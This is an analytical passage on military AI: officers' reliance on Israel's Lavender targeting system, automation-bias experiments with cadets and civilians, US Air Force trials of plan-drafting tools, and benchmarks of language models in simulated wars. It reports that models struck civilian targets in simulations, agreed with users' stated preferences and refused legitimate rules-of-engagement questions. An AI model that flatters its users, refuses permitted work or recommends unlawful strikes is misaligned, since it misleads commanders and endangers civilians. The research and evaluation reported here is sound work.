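The IDF acknowledges that both systems exist and that it has used them to find targets. Insiders told two news organisations that Lavender scored people and that soldiers checked its results less thoroughly early in the war, though the two organisations may have spoken to some of the same anonymous sources. The more specific figures, including the 37,000 names, the 90% accuracy and the 20 seconds, come from +972's officers. Later accounts have changed some of these figures. For example, the Lieber Institute, citing +972, writes of "at least 37,000" recommendations, but B. gave 37,000 as the peak.

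RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch (2024), whose evidence included personal data about Gaza residents that the military had apparently put online by mistake, considered Lavender's ratings problematic and risky.

Reporting since then has covered the scale of the military's AI use more than its accuracy. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been before the week of the Hamas attack, but this figure does not show how much of that use involved targeting. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis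 that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

### Ignorance and acceptance

Training can help an officer who does not know that a system makes mistakes, but it would have done little for B., who knew the reported error rate and the most common cause of the errors. He might well have met the Political Declaration's standard of sufficiently understanding the system. Automation bias is also not a good description of an officer who follows an order to treat the machine's output as correct.

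B. defended relying on Lavender by saying he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief and anger can distort judgement, and if people choosing targets by hand were wrong 15% of the time, Lavender would have been more accurate. But no published account gives the human error rate. The length of the list also matters. If people chose 100 names by hand and 15% were wrong, they would put 15 people in danger by mistake, compared with Lavender's 3,700.

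Another officer argued that it was worth taking the time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. This reasoning is partly backwards. At 90% accuracy, there are nine correct strikes for every mistaken one, so the strikes are worthwhile only if nine correct strikes do more good than one mistake does harm. Killing a junior militant brings little military benefit (one source called such people "garbage targets"), so the army should have needed more confidence before attacking him. Strikes on commanders also needed careful checks because they endangered far more civilians. The IDF's own rules require a separate assessment for each strike, so the average for the list cannot justify an individual strike.

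Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. This is plausible if the officers' accounts are right, because each target would have had its own score and approval, even though the most important decision was where to set the score threshold for all of them.

The people who set the threshold and the rules for checking could change such a policy by fixing a minimum score that subordinates may not lower, ordering a new accuracy test whenever the threshold changes, or restoring the requirement for a second human source. They would also need to control who can add names. One officer told +972 that he had put about 1,200 people into the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

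## Experiments on how officers and civilians take machine advice

The Israeli officers who described Lavender had superiors demanding targets, so it is hard to tell how they would have treated its advice without that pressure. Experiments remove the orders and the urgency. They can also test a claim behind the Political Declaration, that people who understand AI are less prone to automation bias. The evidence so far only partly supports this claim. In one experiment, American cadets followed wrong advice from software less than half as often as civilians of a similar age, but the researchers could not show that training was the reason.

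### Friend or enemy

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. A guide showed which features to compare: the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

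Participants had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. The pictures showed only part of the aircraft, and in the five harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden. Participants answered, received advice and could then change their answers.

The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The survey described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these circumstances or as still in training, and its advice was either right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The conditions came up about equally often, so the advice was right only about half the time regardless of how the adviser was described, and participants had little way of knowing this.

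Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. It would therefore be unfair to call it bias when he changes his answer to match a supposedly well-tested system, because that is a sensible choice.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. The advice contradicted their first answer about half the time, so if they changed only when contradicted, they switched in a little under half of the disagreements. They followed the human analyst most when the survey described both advisers as extensively tested, but preferred the algorithm when it described both as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect a half-trained human to make more mistakes than half-trained software.

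People who did better in practice were less likely to change their answers after advice from the algorithm. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none of the practice aircraft.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it and reject its advice. People who knew a little would feel they understood it without knowing where it fails, and would rely on it too much. Those who knew a lot would recognise both its uses and its weaknesses. The idea comes from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it. For instance, someone who has read that software can beat doctors at reading scans may not know that it can fail on scans from a different hospital.

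To test this, they combined three measures into an index of AI background from 0 to 1. Familiarity covered how much people had heard or read about AI, experience covered programming and the use of AI products, and knowledge came from two quiz questions. Only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both questions fully correctly, so the quiz counted for a fifth of the index.

The results roughly followed the expected pattern. With other characteristics held at their averages, people with the lowest AI background had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer on the algorithm's advice. That chance rose to 25% with more background, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. For familiarity alone, it rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, before falling to 22%. This fits the idea that merely hearing about AI makes people too ready to believe it.

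The curve is least certain at the highest index scores. The published coefficients imply that the estimate reaches 16% only at a score of 1, and nobody in the sample scored above 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary table, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people who know nothing. The simple averages also fall among the better-informed quarter of participants, so the decline probably isn't just a product of the formula, but the experiment included very few real experts.

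The curve also measures how often people took the advice, not whether they were right to take it. An expert who changes his answer 16% of the time could be rejecting good advice as well as bad.

Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice, getting fewer than three aircraft right. When those with little AI background changed an answer, they corrected a mistake rather than spoiling a right answer about 50% of the time, which is what chance would produce. Those with the most AI background did so nearly 70% of the time. So some people with more AI background did tell good advice from bad, although the survey can't show that their knowledge was the cause. They may have been more attentive.

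### West Point cadets and civilians

Because the general public is an imperfect guide to how officers behave, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

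The cadets knew more about AI, averaging 0.41 on the knowledge index against 0.25 for the civilians. They found AI more exciting but were also more cautious. Among civilians, those who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could find the right answer from the picture. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Both groups appeared equally likely to reject correct advice, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

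Cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it described the adviser as still in training (4.6%). Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, with no explanation for the discrepancy, so the contrast between the two descriptions is more informative than the percentages.

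Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' greater reliance on the "extensively tested" adviser as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on well-tested systems is sensible, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment because both advisers were wrong equally often. An officer who does so is safe only if the testing took place and was described honestly.

### What the percentages count

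The paper gives a second pair of figures for following wrong advice, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI. These figures are about twice the first pair, but the adjustment is not the main reason for the difference.

The figures differ because the two calculations include different trials. With 702 civilians, five easy rounds each and advice from the algorithm in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 easy trials with the algorithm's advice. The paper's total is 1,592, so it must include trials in which the algorithm was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. The regression leaves those trials out. Dividing the same errors by half the total, to count only trials with wrong advice, gives almost the regression's figures. In the table, the counts in the first, second and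 fourth rows are from the paper, and the other rows assume that half of the advice was wrong.

| Easy rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed answer to match wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | About 18% | About 8% |
| Did not change answer after right advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of trials with right advice | About 90% | About 89% |

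The higher figures are more useful to a commander because they estimate how often people follow bad advice when they get it. However, there is little evidence about each cadet, since a cadet received wrong advice from the algorithm about once, on average, in the easy rounds. The whole result for cadets is based on 20 errors.

The last row of the table almost certainly overstates how often both groups rejected correct advice, which it puts at nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues count someone as following advice only if he changes his answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, heard the algorithm agree and kept his answer therefore seems to have been counted as rejecting good advice. The paper's description of which trials it kept is ambiguous, but the totals are too large to include only trials where the participant and the algorithm disagreed.

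This could hide a real difference between the groups. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, they would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 trials with right advice. They corrected 29 of these, or about half. If civilians' first answers were right 52% of the time, as they were during practice, they would have started with a wrong answer in about 382 of 796 such trials. They corrected 78, or about a fifth.

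On those estimates, cadets were much more willing than civilians to take good advice. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this but concluded that their data contradicted it. The estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing hidden. If cadets were right more often in the easy test rounds than in practice, they had fewer mistakes to correct, and 29 would be a larger share of those mistakes. Counting only the trials in which the adviser contradicted the first answer would settle the question. Even then, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, someone who sticks to his answer may be confident in himself rather than distrustful of the machine.

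### Whether training made the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and working with machines. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this helped, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from the civilians in many other ways, and the most important may be their greater skill at identifying aircraft.

A cadet who gets 77% of aircraft right has a good reason to keep his answer when an adviser disagrees. If the adviser is right half the time, the cadet will be right in 77% of their disagreements. A civilian with 52% accuracy will be right in only about half, and so has little reason to prefer either answer. The cadet should therefore change his answer less often than the civilian, even if he knows nothing about AI.

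Studies in other professions also find that wrong machine advice misleads skilled people less. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, students' accuracy fell by 9.6% when the AI was wrong and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online answered teaching questions. When the AI gave a wrong label without explanation, the tutors were still wrong 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Without AI advice, the two groups did not differ significantly on the same measure, so the tutors' experience seems to have helped them mainly in resisting wrong advice.

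The West Point regression partly addresses this concern by adjusting for practice scores. After that adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the civilians', with a plausible range from about 20% to 80% lower. But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill, because someone who guesses will get at least four of the five right nearly one time in five. The adjustment can therefore remove only part of the effect of skill.

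The regression also weakens the case for AI education, because the index of AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. If learning about AI had protected the cadets, both cadets and civilians who knew more about it should have made fewer mistakes. The index is crude: it counts having used a translation app or a film recommendation service, so it could easily miss the benefit of a good course. Still, the paper contains no direct evidence that such a course helped.

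The cadets' place on the earlier curve doesn't settle the matter either. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were further along it, towards the well-informed end. Their average score of 0.41 is beyond the peak in the first survey's simple averages, but almost exactly at the peak of the fitted curve, where reliance on the algorithm is predicted to be highest. The researchers also changed the weights in the index between the two studies, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

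The two groups also took the test at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more students had used chatbots and seen them make things up. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI had probably not changed much either. That may be true of the average person but less true of university students under 25. The civilians also came from nine countries, fewer of them had studied science or engineering, and 43% were men, compared with 72% of the cadets.

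A fairer test would take a few hundred cadets in the same year, teach a randomly chosen half about AI errors, and give everyone the aircraft task. Adding civilian students in the same year would show how much of the gap came from West Point and how much from the passing of time.

Neither survey tested missed alarms, the form of automation bias in officials' accounts of Minab. When no advice arrived, participants went straight to the next picture and had no chance to reconsider. Researchers could test for missed alarms by showing participants twenty aircraft at once, eight of them hostile, with software that marks only six of the eight, then comparing how often people with and without the software find the other two. Cadets who readily reject a wrong label might be no better than anyone else at noticing a hostile aircraft that the software failed to mark.

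### What officers say they trust

Researchers have also surveyed senior officers about AI, mostly about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a war in which the Army used a new AI technology. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, its independence from human control, the rules governing it and the civilian deaths. The officers then rated their trust, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

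Precision raised trust less than one might expect, from an average of 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with people. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than when there were two or fewer. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Which other countries used the technology made little difference.

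One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Such answers are evidence against the idea that officers defer to machines without thinking. But an officer doesn't yet know how many civilians will die when she decides whether to rely on a system. At best, she knows how accurate it was in tests, and these officers gave that about a third as much weight as civilian deaths.

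Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. The descriptions covered a technology in the air, on the ground or in space that carried out tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection. Officers were not asked to take advice from it on strategy, so applying the results to strategic decisions is speculative.

It is also unclear how well stated trust predicts behaviour. In the nine-country survey, people who trusted AI more were more likely to take its advice. But in the comparison with West Point, beliefs about AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so an officer who reports distrusting AI may still accept a wrong label.

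*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, came closer to the real job by using a detailed replica of a military targeting system. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and less of it when the system explained its recommendations.

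The officers who described approving Lavender's targets in 20 seconds were far less cautious than the participants in the experiment. But the officers were under orders, while participants in an experiment can reject a strike without annoying a superior. The participants' reluctance was a mistake only if the software's advice was at least as good as the human alternative.

### Machines that are nearly always right

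Users learn about a system from experience as well as from courses, and they can stop checking its output if it has been reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who often see a machine fail have a reason to keep checking it and get practice doing so.

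*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The researchers gave them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
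|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared each radiologist's results on right and wrong suggestions, so it can't show how much the ten good suggestions at the start contributed to the effect.

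A more accurate system can be the better choice even if its users become complacent. Suppose a system labels 1,000 images with 90% accuracy and a watchful user catches 60 of its 100 errors, leaving 40. A system with 99% accuracy makes ten errors, so even if a complacent user catches only one, nine remain. But complacency does more harm when conditions change and accuracy falls. If bad weather cuts the better system's accuracy to 70%, it makes 300 errors. A complacent user who still catches only a tenth of them misses 270, while a watchful user who catches 60% misses 120.

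A commander can't fix complacency by telling users to stay alert, because for months they have been right to accept almost all of the system's advice. They need a signal that conditions have changed, such as an order suspending the system in bad weather. Practice runs with planted errors would also help by making failures common enough to be worth looking for.

### Warning people about errors

The most direct test of the policy is to tell people that a system makes mistakes and see whether they follow its mistakes less often. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three such experiments, using a classification task and an AI that made a systematic mistake. In the first, some participants received precise figures on how often the AI was wrong, and in the second, some received only a general warning. In both, the participants who were informed made fewer errors and followed the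 biased advice less.

In the third experiment, the general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping them, but it did make them less likely to repeat the AI's mistake later, when they worked alone. The tendency to repeat such mistakes is a problem for military staffs. An analyst who has spent a month with a classifier that mistakes water tankers for missile launchers may start making the same mistake herself, so she can no longer serve as an independent check on it.

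Earlier studies cited in the paper had found that such information did not necessarily reduce compliance with wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on human reliance on AI, also finds mixed results for the methods researchers have tried. It reports that explanations, which are meant to help users judge advice, have often led them to rely on it too much.

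People who are told only that the AI can be wrong don't know which answers to doubt, unlike the officer in the foggy-image example. None of these experiments taught soldiers the particular conditions in which a system fails and then compared their errors under those conditions with their errors elsewhere. Until someone runs that trial, the evidence that understanding a system's limits better reduces automation bias among officers will be mostly indirect.

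When people see advice may matter as much as what they know. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less easily misled if they made their own judgment first. The aircraft task had the same safeguard, because everyone committed to an answer before receiving advice. Maven's users often cannot do this, because the software has already labelled the object they are looking at. The cadets' 8% may therefore be too optimistic for systems that show the answer first. An armed force could test this cheaply by hiding the labels on a sample of images until analysts had entered their own.

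## Language models that draft courses of action

Armed forces have begun to try using large language models to draft courses of action. A commander who receives three fluent drafts has no correct answer to compare them with, whereas the researchers in the West Point experiment could count each mistake because every aircraft belonged to one side or the other. In US Air Force experiments, software drafted plans much faster than officers did. The best tool also produced a larger share of usable plans, but the Air Force itself decided which plans were usable.

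### From an order to a draft

Suppose a brigade has to move a fuel convoy across a river before dawn. The staff gives a language model the order from higher headquarters, a description of the roads and the two bridges, the last known enemy positions, and constraints such as keeping out of the town. The model writes three plans, each with a route, timings, an escort and a list of risks. Officers compare them, reject one that passes too close to the enemy, and ask for a new version in case rain closes the southern road. The commander picks a plan, and the staff turns it into orders.

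Commanders using COA-GPT, an experimental system, enter the mission as text or images and receive candidate plans within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). The system takes its military doctrine from material supplied with the request, so nobody has to retrain the model. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project begun in 2025, is more ambitious. According to Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), it is meant to draft operation plans and orders for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe and try them out in automated wargames.

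A developer can test a vehicle detector on 1,000 photographs and count the wrong labels. Plans for the convoy are harder to test because several might work, and how well each works depends on what the enemy does. The staff also sees only the result of the plan it carries out. If the convoy crosses the northern bridge safely, nobody learns whether the southern one would have been safer.

Reviewers can still check parts of a plan, such as whether a bridge can bear the lorries and whether the lorries have enough fuel. A plan that passes is viable, meaning that the force could carry it out. It may still be a bad plan, for example if the enemy is watching the bridge.

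### The Air Force's planning sprints

The most detailed public figures on machine-made plans come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In each two-week experiment, companies and an Air Force software team built tools alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force has not disclosed which tools used language models. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, has discussed the risk of language models inventing things, which suggests that some did.

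| Experiment | Software's task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted | Decisions seven times faster | Errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft whole courses of action | Under a minute, against 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
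| MASH, May 2026 | Sort information, match forces and draft plans | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | Not published |

In the first experiment, American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, according to Henley's (2025) official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Because everyone used the tools second, practice may explain some of the gain.

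Sources give different figures for the speed gain in the second experiment. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund puts it at 16-fold. Major General Robert Claude gave the times in the table, eight seconds and 16 minutes, which imply a 120-fold gain for each batch. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a 400-fold gain after also accounting for the number of plans in each batch.

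These are speeds for producing plans, before anyone checks them. If an officer needs three minutes to check a plan, he needs half an hour to check the ten machine-made plans. The three human plans would take 16 minutes to write and nine to check, or 25 minutes in all. The software saves time only if he can safely ignore most of its plans, for instance by checking only the three it ranks highest.

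Claude said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to review them for the foreseeable future. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. An officer in a hurry could easily miss that. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

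Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that about 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid and that a single correction would have raised this above 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At a 70% validity rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid.

The third experiment came closest to staff planning. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to reroute aircraft from a damaged base, protect a drifting warship and solve similar problems. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 48% of the operators' plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97% of the best tool's.

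This does not mean that software plans twice as well as officers. Ohlund gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and the Air Force deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and little time. They had to remember about 20 pages of briefing, and some forgot or misremembered it. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could process them. The Air Force also compared the people's overall result with the score of the best of seven teams' tools, and did not publish the other six scores. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for use.

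It is also unclear who marked the plans. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force did. Henley mentions an "assessment team" at the first experiment, but does not say who judged the plans at the third, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Assessors who work for the service that wants the software, and who know which plans the software wrote, may favour those plans without meaning to. To reduce this risk, officers from outside the programme could mark the same plans without being told which ones the software wrote.

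Weather was Claude's example of what the tools got wrong, but the third experiment's simulation could not fully include it, so staff announced closed airfields and delays themselves. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days.

Drafting courses of action is also one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can execute. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97% of the time, about 67% of the plans would be right, assuming the errors were independent and nobody corrected them.

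The Air Force began linking steps in May 2026, using tools from different companies for each. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says early trends resemble the previous results but the analysis is unfinished. Henley gives no figures for speed or viability in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a September 2026 release about the latest sprint. Ohlund wants the experiments to present problems with no perfect answer. This would make them more realistic, but the results would depend even more on who grades the answers.

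### Strikes on civilians in simulated wars

A viable plan may still be illegal. Drinkall's benchmark, published in October 2025, measured how often language models chose unlawful or doubtful targets in a simulated air war. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

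The "red lines" in the title are strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, which the law of war forbids. The "grey zones" are strikes on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, which may be lawful in some circumstances.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian target struck | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
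| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The models clearly differed in how often they crossed a red line, but the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. The region made little difference to strikes on civilian targets. To compare severity, Drinkall gave each target a casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average figure for the civilian and dual-use targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

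The totals also imply that the strikes on civilian targets came in clusters. LLaMA-3.1 made about 104 across the 20 simulations where it made any, and Gemini-2.5 made 27 across five, so both averaged about five in each of those simulations. This is possibly because each turn began with a summary of earlier events, so one attack may have made the next more likely. A staff that has revised a plan with a model for hours could guard against this drift by starting a new session from the original order and comparing the two results.

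The benchmark is weaker evidence about staff advice than about differences between models. The models governed countries, and nobody reviewed their choices. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression. A simulation also gave each model 84 chances to hit a civilian target, one for each country on each turn. No people played the game for comparison, so the benchmark doesn't show whether officers would have done better or worse.

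All three companies have since released newer models, but the further tests published in 2026 did not try the newest ones on real staff work. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, mostly small or older ones, on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o tied for the top score, 95.4%, but it had struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model will draft lawful plans.

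*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing planning. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, and measured separately whether a model mentioned the applicable legal limits and whether its recommendation respected them. The leading commercial models' recommendations mostly complied, but those of small models designed for portable computers broke the law in nearly 70% of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information or compressed the models to run on weaker hardware. A headquarters therefore needs test results for the version installed on its own computers, because the version in a vehicle may be much weaker than the one the developer advertised.

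### Checking a plan that reads well

Users of a language model have to watch for weaknesses that a vehicle detector doesn't have. Probasco and colleagues warned in general terms that such models can invent facts and reasons. In the convoy plan, the model might write that the southern bridge can carry 60 tonnes when the engineers' report gives 30, and the sentence would read as smoothly as a true one. Users can check for such errors by having the model cite a document for every figure the plan depends on and having an officer open those documents. Ordinary software can recalculate distances and fuel.

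Supplying the model with verified documents reduces invention, and Ohlund's team observed none at the third DASH experiment, where the tools worked from the briefing package. However, the model can still draw on passages that don't fit the situation. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes a tool that finds passages in a tactical text and uses them to answer Brazilian fighter pilots' questions. One pattern in the pilots' ratings appeared whichever model wrote the answers, so the developers suspected that the passages were the cause. Only three pilots took part, too few to show how often the tool goes wrong. An officer should check both that the model copied the cited paragraph correctly and that the paragraph fits the situation.

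A model's stated reasons need a different test, because they may not be what produced its recommendation. DefenseScoop reports that the DASH 2 software often explained its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. Asking for reasons can still improve a plan, since Li and colleagues found that models broke the law less when they set out their reasoning first. Suppose a model recommends the northern bridge "because the southern road floods". An officer can add to the request that the southern road is dry and run it again. If the model still recommends the northern bridge but gives a new reason, the officer has learned not to rely on the first one.

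Lavigne and colleagues warned that language models tend to agree with their users. If a request mentions that the commander likes the northern route, the model's support for that route is very weak evidence in its favor. Staff should leave the commander's preference out of the request. They can also open two sessions, arguing for the northern route in one and the southern route in the other. If the model agrees both times, they should ignore its recommendation and look only at the facts it raised.

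Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answer. Johns and colleagues found that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to make some models refuse legitimate questions about the rules of engagement. Since drafts take seconds, a staff can submit three versions of the same order, rewording it and rearranging the facts each time. If the route changes, the choice is probably close or the model has overlooked something. Three matching answers can still be wrong, because a false weight limit for a bridge in the data would produce the same mistake every time.

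When a language model writes that a plan is "90% likely to succeed", it generates the figure the same way as the rest of its text, and the figure may not reflect any count of successes. The Air Force's experimental targeting system showed how far stated confidence can exceed accuracy. A headquarters can't learn the true success rate of plans it never carried out, but it can keep a record of the model's claims that someone later checked. If 35 of the 50 claims that a model called near certain proved true, officers could treat "near certain" as about 70%. Until they have such a record, officers should delete the model's percentages before the plan reaches the commander.

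All this could take an hour. A staff with only ten minutes should check the two or three facts that would make the plan fail if they were false, starting with the bridge's weight limit.

### More options and less practice

One argument for these tools is that they can suggest options operators would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger saw this as the software's purpose. He told DefenseScoop during the second DASH experiment that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a surveillance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Drafting plans faster also leaves more time to compare them, unless commanders use that time to demand more plans.

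A model can also challenge assumptions, for example by listing ways the enemy could stop the convoy. Mucheberger's remark supports this use, but the published DASH results do not measure how often the software changed an operator's mind for the better.

Ten drafts may offer less choice than they seem to, because all ten may share one idea, such as sending the convoy over the northern bridge. Planners may also anchor on the first draft, meaning that they adjust it instead of thinking the problem through from the start. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Building on a draft is a sensible way to save time, but an officer who does so may never ask whether the convoy should use a bridge at all.

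The direct evidence for anchoring comes from outside military planning. The trainee teachers who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice were harder to mislead. A staff could copy this by having one officer sketch a plan for five minutes before anyone opens the software's drafts.

Loss of skill is harder to demonstrate, because none of the published DASH results covers how well operators planned after using the tools for a long time. The finding that people keep repeating an AI's mistakes when they work alone suggests that the risk is real. A person would also get little practice at drafting in the more automated arrangement that Ohlund describes in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, where the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and the person makes the final decisions.

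Mucheberger also admitted that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons and sensors. The software therefore helps him most with the parts of a plan where he is least able to spot its mistakes. He could ask a space or naval officer to check those parts, if the headquarters still has one. To measure any loss of skill, the Air Force could have the same battle managers use the tools for six months and then plan without them, as they did at the start of the first experiment.
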